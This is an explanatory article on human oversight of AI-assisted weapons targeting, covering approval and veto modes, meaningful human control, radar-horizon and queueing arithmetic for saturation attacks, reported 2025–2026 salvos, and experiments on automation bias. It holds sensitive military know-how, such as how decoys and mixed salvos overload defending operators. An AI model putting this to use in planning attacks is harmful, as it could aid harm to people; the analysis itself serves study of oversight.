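# Human oversight of AI-assisted targeting under time pressure and saturation attack

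## What does human control of a weapon consist of, and what shortens the time for it?

Human oversight of AI-assisted targeting is the control that people keep over an attack when machines do much of the finding, classifying and choosing of targets. These machines range from radar-guided guns on warships to software that sifts surveillance data and recommends targets for a bombing campaign. Usually a person must agree before a weapon fires, or can stop it from firing. The value of that role depends heavily on the decision window, which is the time between when a person can first see a possible target and when a decision can no longer change the outcome. The window may last days for a building on a target list, but only seconds for a missile skimming the sea towards a ship.

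Weapons that can fire by themselves have existed for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range; Aegis, a warship's combined radar and missile system; Patriot, a land-based missile battery; and Harpy-type drones, which loiter in the air until they find a target. Under defined conditions, each can select and attack a target without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. An engagement is the use of a weapon against one target, from selection to firing.

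### One engagement, step by step

Ship defence shows the sequence most clearly because engineers have automated every step. *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) describes the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, which links a ship's sensors to its missiles, guns and decoys. The paper opens with an imagined night action from a planning document, which lasts less than five minutes. A rogue aircraft and shore batteries fire cruise missiles at three amphibious ships off a coast where tensions are high.

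People make the first decisions before any missile is detected. Earlier in the evening, the tactical action officers, who run the fight from each ship's control room, enter the settings that govern how the system may respond. The sensors then search, and detect low-flying missiles as they cross the horizon. Software joins successive measurements into a track, which is a path with a speed and a heading, and merges the readings of several sensors on several ships. Nobody could do this by hand for so many targets. The main Aegis radar can follow more than 100 at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). The crew sees only the finished tracks on a display.

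Identification assigns a label to each track. In Whitely's scenario, the aircraft starts as "unknown, assumed friendly", becomes "unknown, assumed hostile" when it leaves the stream of commercial traffic, and becomes "positive hostile" once missiles separate from it. A person can add information the sensors lack, such as that an airliner is running late or that an ally's transponder is broken. A wrong label affects every later step, because the rest of the system works just as well against the wrong aircraft.

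The next step is deciding whether to fire. The software ranks the threats, assigns weapons to them and computes when to fire. The officer must judge whether the label is right, what else the weapon might hit, and whether the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when and against what its members may use weapons) allow the shot. Most arguments about human control concern this step, and a crew can hand it over entirely to the software.

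The machine carries out the firing. A fire-and-forget missile guides itself after launch, so the time for a human decision ends when the missile leaves the ship. Other weapons allow more time. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes a 1999 American strike in Serbia in which an officer was steering a weapon using the camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and the supposed radar site looked like a church. Three seconds before impact, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field.

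Last, sensors assess whether the target is gone or needs another shot. This assessment may also be the operator's first sign of a fault because, as Scharre points out, operators may discover a failure only after it has happened.

The U.S. Navy fact file *MK 15* (2021) describes Phalanx as a gun that does its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. Against missiles and aircraft it fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, so about 21 seconds of continuous fire would empty it. A person would have to act well within that time to interrupt a mistaken burst.

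### Approval, veto and automatic fire

A crew can share these steps with the machine in four ways. In practice, they differ in what happens when the person does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or lack of time.

| Mode | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Selects the target, aims and fires | No shot |
| Approval | Agrees to each engagement the machine proposes | No shot |
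| Veto | Watches, and can stop the machine | The weapon fires |
| Fully automatic | Switches the weapon on beforehand | The weapon fires, and nobody can step in |

Much of the literature uses other terms for approval and veto. Scharre calls approval "semi-autonomous" operation, with a human "in the loop", and veto "supervised autonomous" operation, with a human "on the loop". In fully autonomous operation, the human is "out of the loop". The mode that a ship's crew calls automatic is normally veto in the sense used here, because sailors on board watch the system and can shut it down.

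Defence against incoming fire can work with an operator approving each target. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds aimed at bases, tracks them automatically and marks off zones around friendly aircraft where it will not fire, but an operator confirms each target before the gun engages. In 2016, Scharre counted at least 30 countries with comparable defensive systems that could switch to veto, where the weapon fires unless the operator stops it, for attacks in which engagements come faster than operators can respond.

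Moving from approval to veto changes how much harm a fault can do. Approval puts a pause between engagements, in which a person can notice that something is wrong. Under veto, the number of wrong shots depends on how quickly the supervisor notices the fault and stops the weapon. If a faulty weapon turned to a new target every five seconds, and its supervisor needed twenty seconds to notice and shut it off, it would complete about four engagements first.

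A decision-support system identifies, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to attack to a person. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that can choose its targets and attack them by itself after somebody has switched it on. An autonomous weapon that a person supervises and can stop is called operator-supervised. These categories depend on who makes the choice, regardless of how carefully they make it. An officer who accepts every recommendation within seconds will hit much the same targets as an autonomous weapon would.

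The Ship Self-Defense System can fall into either category with the same radars, missiles and computers, depending on its setting. A US Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes the system's options as ranging from a "tactical decision aid", which only recommends when to engage and with what, to an "automatic weapon system", which fires, jams or launches decoys by itself. In Whitely's scenario, the officers first evaluate the targets and engage them in semi-automatic mode, then switch to full automatic for the last kills. One ship, cut off from the shared data network, survives because its system reacts automatically.

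So whether this is an autonomous weapon can change from one minute to the next. It can also depend on standing policy. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself, though operators reportedly have a person make the final decision on each target. A new order could end that practice without any change to the drone.

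### What makes control meaningful

Article 36 (2016), the British campaign group that coined the phrase "meaningful human control", started from two premises. The first is that a machine applying force with no human control at all is unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, without clarity or awareness, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Meaningful human control therefore requires people to understand, decide on and answer for a use of force, and to do more than formally authorise it. On this view, approval mode alone does not ensure human control.

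Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that the person controlling a weapon should act as a fail-safe to prevent breaches of the law of war, make it possible to hold someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent rather than a machine takes decisions about people's lives and property. A tired operator who approves a queue of targets without assessing them does none of this, even if the log records a human approval every time.

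The lists of conditions differ in wording more than in substance. Article 36 asks for predictable and transparent technology, accurate information about the aim, the weapon and its surroundings, timely judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, build on NATO research that breaks control into six dimensions, each a matter of degree:

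- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- the ability to change what the system does
- time to decide and to act
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system
- the ability to predict what the system will do.

In short, a person needs enough information, enough time and the power to intervene, and must bear responsibility for the result.

Time is one of six dimensions of human control, and the other five depend on it. Boardman and McNeish give a sample engineering requirement for time: the system must allow a trained person sufficient time to understand the situation, understand the state of the system, predict its behaviour, make an informed decision and carry it out. That requirement includes all five of the other dimensions, because each involves mental or physical work that takes time. Boardman and McNeish don't specify a number of seconds, so each project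 has to set its own.

Time pressure limits how much information an officer can use. Even if a screen holds everything the officer needs to know, an officer with four seconds will read perhaps one line of it. The power to intervene shrinks too. Scharre compares it to the steering wheel of a self-driving car, which adds real safety at low speed with an attentive driver but offers "merely the illusion of control" at highway speed in dense traffic. Responsibility also suffers, because someone who had no time to choose otherwise can still be held formally responsible. Diplomats at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have taken up the term "nominal human control" for people whose presence satisfies a policy but who have little or no agency. Boardman and McNeish connect it with the "moral crumple zone", the idea that a human operator may absorb the blame for a system as the front of a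 car absorbs a crash.

More time does not guarantee control. An analyst with a whole afternoon and a wrong map can still approve the wrong building. A long gap between judgement and impact can also weaken control, because information about who is in an area goes out of date. Article 36 argues that the longer a weapon operates alone and the wider the area it covers, the less its user can predict.

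The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by Article 36 and finds no consensus on how much control is enough. ICRC (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, accepts that the usual conditions for such control are carefully made but doubts that people can meet them, given the limits of human cognition, the basis on which algorithms reach their results, and the short time in which such systems act. Boardman and McNeish hold that control may have to come earlier where live supervision is too slow, as in the last-ditch defence of a ship or base. It would then come from the people who decide where, when and within what limits the system operates.

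Even with enough time, people may use a machine's advice badly. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alarm, instead of checking for oneself. An operator shows it by firing because the label reads "hostile", or by relaxing because no alarm has sounded. Scharre writes that "unwarranted trust" in automation contributed to the Patriot battery's shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003, and warns that such trust leaves a human in the loop in name only. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Correcting one tendency can worsen the other, because an operator who has learned to distrust every alert may hesitate over a real missile.

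### Imposed and chosen time pressure

A decision window can be short for two different reasons. The first, imposed time pressure, comes from an incoming weapon. Once a missile crosses a ship's horizon, its arrival time limits how long an officer can spend checking the track. Whitely calls reaction time the critical driver in defending a ship against the most advanced missiles. An attacker can increase the pressure by using faster weapons or more of them. In a saturation attack, more weapons arrive close together than the defence can identify and engage one by one, so time spent on one track leaves less for the next.

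Chosen time pressure comes from a force's own wish to strike sooner or more often. Suppose software gives a headquarters a list of 200 buildings and the commander wants them hit by tomorrow. The reviewers then have minutes for each, though no attack is incoming and most of the buildings will still be there next week. This kind of haste worried critics at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

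The difference matters because the usual case for veto, or for automatic fire, rests on imposed pressure, where the ship may sink if the crew waits. American policy gives some weight to this. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks" don't need the special senior review that other autonomous weapons do. That argument doesn't apply to a headquarters that wants to hit more buildings in a day. The headquarters may have another good argument, such as that a faster campaign will end the war sooner, but then it has to weigh the added speed against the mistakes that a slower review would have caught.

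Some deadlines are partly imposed and partly chosen. People hunting an enemy rocket launcher that will fire or drive away within the hour face a real deadline, although they can still let it go. Earlier choices also affect the length of an imposed window. Whitely notes that the Navy's plans placed ships within range of missiles fired from the shore, and in the imagined night action the commanders had kept the rules of engagement highly restrictive to avoid starting a war. That caution left the crews less room to fight, and so less time to decide once the missiles were in the air.

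## How much time does a saturation attack leave for each decision?

When an incoming missile imposes the deadline, a few distances and speeds are enough to estimate the decision window. The missile has to travel from the range at which a radar first detects it to the closest range at which an interceptor can still usefully hit it. The crew loses part of that time at each end. At the start, the radar needs several measurements before the software can form a track, and until then nobody has anything to judge. At the finish, the interceptor needs time to fly out, so it must leave before the missile reaches the minimum range. The crew has the remainder:

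decision window = (detection range − minimum intercept range) ÷ closing speed − tracking time − interceptor's flight time

Interceptors have a minimum range because they need distance to pick up speed and steer, and because the wreckage of a missile hit very close to the ship can still strike it.

### Detection range and the radar horizon

Against a low-flying missile, the curve of the Earth usually limits the detection range. A straight line from an antenna at height h touches the Earth's surface at a distance of about √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. Air normally bends radar beams slightly downwards, so they reach a little further than a straight line would. Engineers allow for this by multiplying the Earth's radius of 6,371 km by 4/3, as in RF Essentials' *Radar Horizon Calculation for Low-Altitude Detection*, a guide from a vendor of radar parts. With the height in metres, the distance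 comes to 4.12√h kilometres. The missile's own height extends the range in the same way, so the two distances add up:

d ≈ 4.12(√h1 + √h2)

Here d is the radar horizon in kilometres, h1 the height of the radar and h2 the height of the missile, both in metres.

The horizon can take away most of an air-defence system's range against low-flying targets. A blog post on Russian air defences, *range vs radar horizon* (2008), gives the S-300PM missile system an engagement range of 3 to 200 km and a minimum target altitude of 10 m. With the radar at sea level, the formula gives a horizon of only 13 km for a target at that altitude. A radar can detect a ballistic missile from much further away because the missile climbs far above the horizon.

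### One missile, then four

The inputs in this example are illustrative and don't describe a particular ship. The radar stands 20 m above the sea and the missile flies at 5 m, so the radar horizon is about 27.6 km. The interceptor flies at 600 m/s and must hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship. The system needs 6 seconds to form a track.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
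| Time to fly the 22.6 km from horizon to minimum range | 75 s | 25 s |
| Tracking time | 6 s | 6 s |
| Interceptor's flight time over 5 km | 8 s | 8 s |
| Decision window | about 61 s | about 11 s |
| Share for each of four missiles, handled one after another | about 15 s | under 3 s |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the time left for a decision to less than a fifth, because tracking and the interceptor's flight take 14 seconds whatever the missile's speed. At about 1,600 m/s, those 14 seconds would leave no time to decide. Hypersonic missiles fly faster than that, though the ones that cruise at high altitude come into radar view much sooner.

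Even these figures are generous, because they assume that the radar detects the missile as soon as it crosses the horizon. Over water, reflections from the surface can cancel the direct echo and hide a low missile for several kilometres more. The weather also moves the horizon, so a crew can't count on a fixed number of seconds learned in training. RF Essentials notes that a temperature inversion can extend the horizon and that other conditions can shorten it. If the air did not bend the beam at all, the window against the faster missile would fall from 11 seconds to about 7. If the air bent the beam enough to double the Earth's effective radius, the window would be about 18 seconds.

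The table also allows for only one shot. If the crew wants time to fire again after a miss, and needs 3 seconds to see that the first interceptor has missed, the first interception has to happen further out. This leaves about 44 seconds for the first decision against the slower missile. Against the faster one, a second shot is impossible even if the crew decides instantly. The crew could fire two interceptors together, but it would commit both on a single, hurried judgement.

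Fifteen seconds may be enough to read a track's speed, height and heading and ask a colleague one question, but three seconds is barely enough to notice the label. Verney and Vinçotte (2021), in *Human-On-the-Loop*, conclude that missile defence can become too fast for people to apply sound judgement, and that only rule-based software could then control the task for a limited time. Both are retired French air force officers who work for Airbus's defence division, which has an interest in selling such software. The arithmetic supports their conclusion for four fast missiles arriving together, but much less for a single missile at 300 m/s, which leaves a trained officer a full minute.

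### What an operator does for each track

The four missiles share one window only because they appear together. If the slower ones crossed the horizon more than a minute apart, the crew could spend the full 61 seconds on each. So the pressure on a crew depends on how fast targets arrive compared with how fast people can deal with them. This makes a saturation attack a queue, like customers arriving at a counter with a fixed number of clerks.

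The time at the counter is the work that each track requires. Grigoraș and Mușat, in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements*, describe that work for defence against drones (C-UAS stands for counter-unmanned aircraft systems). Their procedure has four stages:

1. Detect. Radars and other sensors, on the ground and in the air, pick up something flying in the area.
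2. Identify. The operator establishes whether it is friend or foe. One way is electronic: the system sends a coded query that friendly aircraft answer, or compares the track with known hostile traits. The other is procedural: the operator checks the track's position and timing against flight plans. The operator may also have to ask an airspace control agency.
3. Decide. The operator first judges whether to engage at all, given the rules of engagement, the political climate and the tactical situation. The next choice is between a weapon that destroys the drone and one that disables it without a physical hit, such as jamming, and it depends on the drone's direction, altitude, distance and speed.
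4. Defeat. The operator carries out the attack and confirms the result by eye or by sensor. If the drone is still flying, the operator tries something else until the drone is down or has reached its target.

According to Grigoraș and Mușat, of Romania's Land Forces Academy, operators work through the last three stages by hand in current command systems, even in the US Army's advanced one. They analyse each radar track separately and activate a defence against each hostile one, while also following friendly aircraft and coordinating the wider fight. Grigoraș and Mușat give no times for the stages, so the 30 seconds per identification used below is another illustrative figure. A track that answers the electronic query might take five seconds, and one that requires a call to air traffic control might take several minutes.

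### Sixty drones in ten minutes

Three operators face sixty drones that arrive over ten minutes, and each identification takes one operator 30 seconds. The share of their time that they spend working is:

share of time busy = arrivals per minute × minutes per identification ÷ number of operators

Six arrivals a minute, times half a minute each, divided by three operators, equals exactly 1, so all three work without pause for the whole ten minutes. If the drones came exactly ten seconds apart, the operators would just keep up.

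In a real attack, drones arrive unevenly, so a queue forms. The three operators can clear twelve drones in two minutes. If only eight arrive in that time, the operators are idle for part of it, because they can't check drones that haven't appeared yet. If sixteen arrive in the next two minutes, four have to wait. A team with no slack therefore falls further behind as the attack goes on. If drones arrive at random times, averaging twelve every two minutes, an average of about five would be waiting after ten minutes, according to queueing theory. A new arrival would then wait almost a minute. After forty minutes at the same rate, about eleven would be waiting.

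Small changes have large effects near this limit. With a fourth operator, the team would be busy three quarters of the time and the average queue would shrink to less than one drone. If each identification took 45 seconds instead of 30, three operators would clear four drones a minute. After ten minutes, twenty drones would be waiting, and the last of them would wait another five minutes.

Under approval, a backlog leaves drones that nobody fires at. Under veto, it leads to shots that nobody has checked.

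### Why slow drones can still overload people

A propeller-driven drone gives far more warning than a missile. At 50 m/s and an altitude of 100 m, it would cross the horizon of the same 20 m radar at about 60 km, and the formula then gives a window of about 18 minutes. The radar may detect a small drone much later because its echo is weak. Still, the 18 minutes seems ample for a 30-second check.

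But the extra warning only lets operators postpone the work. Sixty drones at 30 seconds each take half an hour of operator time, whether they fly at 50 m/s or 500 m/s. If one operator faces the same six arrivals a minute and clears two, the backlog grows by four drones a minute, and each minute of the attack adds two minutes to the wait. After nine minutes, a new arrival would wait 18 minutes, which is its whole window. Any later drone would get through before the operator reached it.

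Slow drones also stay on the screen longer. By Little's law, the average number in view equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays. If six drones arrived every minute and each stayed in view for 18 minutes, the display would show about 108 tracks at once. If the drones flew three times as fast, it would show about 36. Any of them can turn towards a new target, so a check made ten minutes ago may be out of date, and the operator has to look again.

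An attacker can exploit the same limit cheaply with decoys, because a decoy takes as much attention as an armed drone until somebody recognises it. Forty armed drones in ten minutes would keep the three operators busy for two thirds of their time, which leaves a reasonable margin. Adding twenty unarmed decoys in the same ten minutes would use up that margin.

Mixed salvos also force operators to choose which threat to handle first. An operator may be ten seconds into checking a drone when a fast missile appears with an 11-second window. Finishing the drone check would take another 20 seconds, too long to stop the missile. The operator has to leave the drone, deal with the missile and then work out where the first check had got to. A person or software must also keep sorting the queue by urgency. Some of the tracks may be the defender's own aircraft, and crews have shot down friendly aircraft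 in such conditions.

### The size of recent salvos

The numbers reported from recent wars are far larger than sixty. Nearly all of them come from the governments doing the fighting:

- On 7 September 2025 Russia sent 805 drones and decoys and 13 missiles against Ukraine, according to the New York Times' *Russia Unleashes Largest Drone Assault of War, Setting Government Building Ablaze*.
- On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, Iran launched 137 ballistic missiles and 209 drones at the United Arab Emirates, by the count in Aletihad's *UAE air defences intercept 137 missiles, 209 drones* (2026).
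- In the 24 hours to the evening of 24 March 2026 Russia launched 948 drones and 34 missiles, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia launches record 948 drones at Ukraine in 24 hours* (2026).
- By the evening of 13 May 2026 Russia had launched 892 drones in an attack that lasted a night and a day, and it sent another 675 the following night, as Shumilin (2026), in *Russian Defence Ministry data indicates Ukraine launched record number of drones*, recounts.
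- In mid-November 2026 Ukraine sent 1,336 drones into Russia overnight, by Moscow's count in ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026).
- On 20 November 2026 Russia launched 404 drones and 84 cruise missiles, together with ballistic missiles and Zircon hypersonic missiles whose number Ukraine did not disclose, as Rannou (2026), in *Russian attacks kill 12, injure 82 across Ukraine over past day*, reported.
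- On 1 December 2026 Russia launched 4 ballistic missiles, 36 cruise missiles and more than 100 drones, according to New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Air Force confirms 23 cruise missiles neutralized* (2026).

Between such peaks, Shumilin puts Russia's routine at no fewer than 100 long-range drones every night.

National totals are a poor measure of the load on any one crew. On 24 March, Ukraine counted 556 drones between 09:00 and 18:00, or about one a minute across the whole country. A single operator covering all of Ukraine and spending 30 seconds on each drone would have been busy about half the time. Saturation happens when many weapons reach the same place within the same few minutes. Few reports give figures for that, but UNN's *Массированная атака рф на Киев и девять областей Украины* (2026) carries a headline reporting about 50 missiles over Ukraine at the same time on 20 November.

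Attackers can also choose when the peak comes. Iran fired 137 ballistic missiles at the Emirates on the first day, 28 February. In *Iran conflict 2026*, Binnie (2026) calculated from official figures that it fired an average of 9.3 a day from 2 to 17 March, so the first day's total was almost fifteen times the later average. A defence staffed for that average would have been overwhelmed on 28 February, but staffing for the peak would have left most of its people idle for the next two weeks.

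The mix of weapons matters as much as the number. On 20 November, Russia's missiles came from different directions. Most of the cruise missiles flew towards western Ukraine, while about 20 ballistic missiles mainly attacked Kyiv and the surrounding region, according to the air force spokesman quoted in New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia fires about 100 missiles at Ukraine* (2026). Drones are also getting faster. Of the 172 that Russia launched on the night of 7 November, 137 had jet engines, according to New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia attacks Ukraine with missiles and 172 drones* (2026). Rannou's *Russian attacks kill 10, injure 58 across Ukraine over past day* (2026) reports that later that month Russia sent 113 drones in one night, of which 76 were jet-powered and others were decoys. Jet drones shorten the long warning that made it possible to put the work off.

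In Ukraine, the fastest weapons have got through most often. According to Interfax-Ukraine, nine of the 13 missiles and 56 of the 805 drones hit something on 7 September 2025. On 20 November 2026, Ukraine reported stopping 79 of 84 cruise missiles and 380 of 404 drones, but only three of the ballistic and Zircon missiles. This fits the formula, in which high speed leaves little time, but it is weak evidence about decisions because ballistic missiles are also harder to hit and few interceptors can reach them.

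The Emirates' defence ministry, by contrast, said that 152 of the 165 ballistic missiles detected by 1 March were destroyed and 13 fell into the sea, while 35 of 541 drones came down inside the country, according to Times of Oman's *UAE air defence intercepts 152 ballistic missiles, over 500 drones* (2026). Binnie is wary of the early claims, which amounted to an unprecedented 100 per cent success rate on the first day if the missiles that fell into the sea needed no interception. Ministry figures from 10 March implied a rate of 95 per cent, and the ministry stopped giving a breakdown after that date. Even the lower rate shows that a well-equipped defence can survive a very large salvo, but it doesn't show whether a person approved each shot, watched the system fire or did neither.

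The load also continued for months. Janes (2026) reports that the Emirates had engaged 433 ballistic missiles, 1,977 drones and 19 cruise missiles by 31 March. Iranian attacks across the Gulf states had passed 7,000 by 3 June and were continuing despite a ceasefire agreed in April, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Attacks on Gulf States Surpass 7,000* (2026).

### What each remedy changes

Each proposed remedy changes one term of the formula or the queue. The table below continues the two worked examples. The first four rows start from the 11 seconds available against one missile at 900 m/s, and the last three start from three operators who are always busy.

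| Remedy | Term it changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the radar from 20 m to 30 m | Detection range | 11 s becomes 15 s |
| Use an interceptor that works down to 3 km | Minimum intercept range, and with it the flight time | 11 s becomes 16 s |
| Double the interceptor's speed | Flight time | 11 s becomes 15 s |
| Form a track in 3 s instead of 6 s | Tracking time | 11 s becomes 14 s |
| Add a fourth operator | Number of operators | Busy 75% of the time |
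| Cut identification to 20 s with better software, displays or training | Time per identification | Busy 67% of the time |
| Stop half the drones before they reach this crew | Arrival rate | Busy 50% of the time |

All four hardware improvements together would lengthen the window to about 26 seconds, which is still less than 7 seconds for each of four missiles. An airborne radar would lengthen it much more if it could pass the track to the ship and help guide the interceptor, because from 3,000 m it could detect the same missile at about 235 km.

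Grigoraș and Mușat want software to shorten the queue at two points. It would help people identify tracks, but people would still decide the label. Once a person had confirmed a track as hostile, the system would choose the weapon and carry out the engagement by itself, handling several targets at once. They describe this second part as "completely free of human error", but it would still act on any wrong label from the first. Their division of labour does let operators spend their limited time on identification.

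Switching from approval to veto means the system can fire without waiting for a person's answer, but it gives that person no more time to judge. Verney and Vinçotte expect the switch to become more common as the tempo rises, and would keep approval for well-staffed settings under less pressure. A commander who sets limits before the attack makes part of the decision before the missile crosses the horizon, when the formula does not yet apply.

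## Does time pressure make people worse at checking a machine's recommendation?

Whether an operator has three seconds or thirty to check a track, they can improve on the machine only by telling its correct labels from its wrong ones. Experiments show fairly consistently that time pressure worsens people's own judgement, and most find that it makes people rely more on a machine. The evidence is less clear on whether it also makes them miss more of the machine's errors, and few experiments have tested military personnel under real time limits.

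### Why haste costs accuracy

Psychologists often explain the speed-accuracy trade-off by treating a decision as a gradual gathering of evidence. An operator who must tell an airliner from a missile takes in one cue after another, such as height, speed and heading. Each cue adds evidence for one answer, though some cues mislead. The operator decides once the evidence for one answer exceeds the evidence for the other by a certain amount, called the threshold. A high threshold takes longer to reach, but it gives the misleading cues time to cancel out. People in a hurry settle for a lower threshold, so they decide sooner and make more mistakes.

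In the simplest mathematical version, known as the drift-diffusion model, the chance of a mistake between two possible answers is:

chance of a mistake = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(2k))

Here k is the threshold's height times the strength of the evidence, divided by the variance of the noise in the evidence. A machine's recommendation can be modelled as a head start that puts the initial balance part of the way towards the machine's answer. The table below uses k = 1.5 for a careful operator and k = 0.75 for a hurried one, with a head start equal to a third of the careful operator's threshold.

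| | Careful operator | Hurried operator |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to decide without advice | 100% | 35% |
| Mistakes without advice | 5% | 18% |
| Mistakes when the machine's advice is right | 2% | 3% |
| Mistakes when the machine's advice is wrong | 13% | 59% |

The same head start covers a third of the distance to a decision for the careful operator but two thirds for the hurried one. Correct advice therefore restores most of the accuracy lost to haste, while wrong advice does much more damage than it would to the careful operator's accuracy. These numbers are illustrative and assume that haste does not change how much the operator trusts the machine. An operator who became suspicious under pressure would give the advice a smaller head start.

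### Why checking takes longer than accepting

An operator can accept a recommendation by reading a line and pressing a button. Checking it requires finding the evidence behind it, judging that evidence, comparing the result with the machine's answer and, if the two differ, working out which is right. Rejecting it may take even longer, because somebody has to find another target or explain the refusal. Accepting might take two seconds whether the decision window is four seconds or a minute, so almost all the time lost when the window shrinks is time for checking.

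According to Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, people cope with a deadline by working faster, concentrating on some of the information, or leaving parts of it out, and they tend to drop what seems least important first. Checking a good machine can easily seem unimportant, because if the machine is right 95 times in 100, 95 of every 100 careful checks change nothing. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, describe an earlier experiment in which people with a reliable automated aid searched medical X-rays less when they had less time.

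Relying on the machine can still be the sensible response. Boussemart and colleagues had 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, match cruise missiles to missions on a screen. They could do this by hand or ask the computer for a plan, which always met the fixed requirements but was usually not the best possible. In one of two five-minute sessions, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again.

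The odds of participants asking the computer for help roughly doubled in that session, and overall scores did not fall measurably. The best result under pressure came from someone who accepted the computer's plan as good enough and adjusted it slightly. Several others said afterwards that they should have used the computer but had felt too rushed to think of it. Because the computer's plans never broke the fixed requirements, the experiment could not show whether hurried people miss a machine's errors.

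### Experiments on identifying targets

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After answering, most saw a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. It came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the text said this adviser had been tested extensively or was still being tested.

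People changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 19 per cent for the people least familiar with AI, peaked at 29 per cent among those who knew a little about it, and fell to 22 per cent for the most familiar. People who were more confident in their own skill switched less often. Those who had identified every aircraft correctly in practice switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got every one wrong.

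Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. The main comparison included only AI advice on the easier pictures, where a careful person could see the right answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
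| Rounds in the comparison | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to the AI's right answer | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The percentages in the table are shares of all rounds, including those where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the text described extensive testing and 4.6 per cent when it said testing was still under way, while the rate for the young members of the public barely changed.

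Kahn and colleagues treat the last row of the table as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. The row may overstate algorithm aversion, because its 516 and 1,592 rounds are about equal to the estimated total of all the easier rounds with AI advice. They therefore seem to include rounds in which the person's first answer was right and already matched the machine's, leaving no reason to switch. The difference in automation bias is better supported, though the experiment can't show whether it comes from the cadets' training, the kind of person West Point admits, or the three years between the two surveys.

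Neither experiment measures the effect of time pressure. Both allowed 10 seconds for easier pictures and 7 for harder ones, but the harder pictures also completely hid one of the aircraft's features. Horowitz and Kahn found about three percentage points more switching on the harder pictures, and either the shorter time or the hidden feature could explain the difference. The time limit also applied to the first identification, which people made before they saw any advice. A test of rushed checking would have to vary the time for the second decision while keeping the pictures the same.

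People making simulated decisions to kill can defer to advice that contains no information. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people tell enemy combatants from civilians under uncertainty, with a robot as adviser. The robot disagreed at random, and people still reversed their identifications. The experiments varied how humanlike the robot was, which made only a modest difference, and were not designed to compare short and long deadlines.

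In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels play drone pilots. The participants had either 15 seconds or 4 to decide whether to attack, with or without AI advice. They attacked in 96 per cent of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2 per cent of those where it clearly was not, and 60 per cent of the dilemmas, where an attack could harm civilians or infrastructure but holding back could endanger allied troops.

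Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the deadline on these rates. People did feel slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had less time. Their average rating, on a scale from −100 to 100, was 73.3 with 15 seconds and 70.8 with 4. AI advice lowered the rating more, from 75.2 to 69.1. Salatino and colleagues take the deadline's effect on responsibility as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to overreliance. But people can feel less responsible without checking any less, and the analysis did not separate right advice from wrong. The effect is therefore better evidence about responsibility, one of the conditions for meaningful human control, than about how well people check.

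### The Air Force's battle-management trials

The US Air Force has been testing AI on a larger scale in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The first took place in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. In each two-week trial, software companies build tools alongside the officers who direct air battles.

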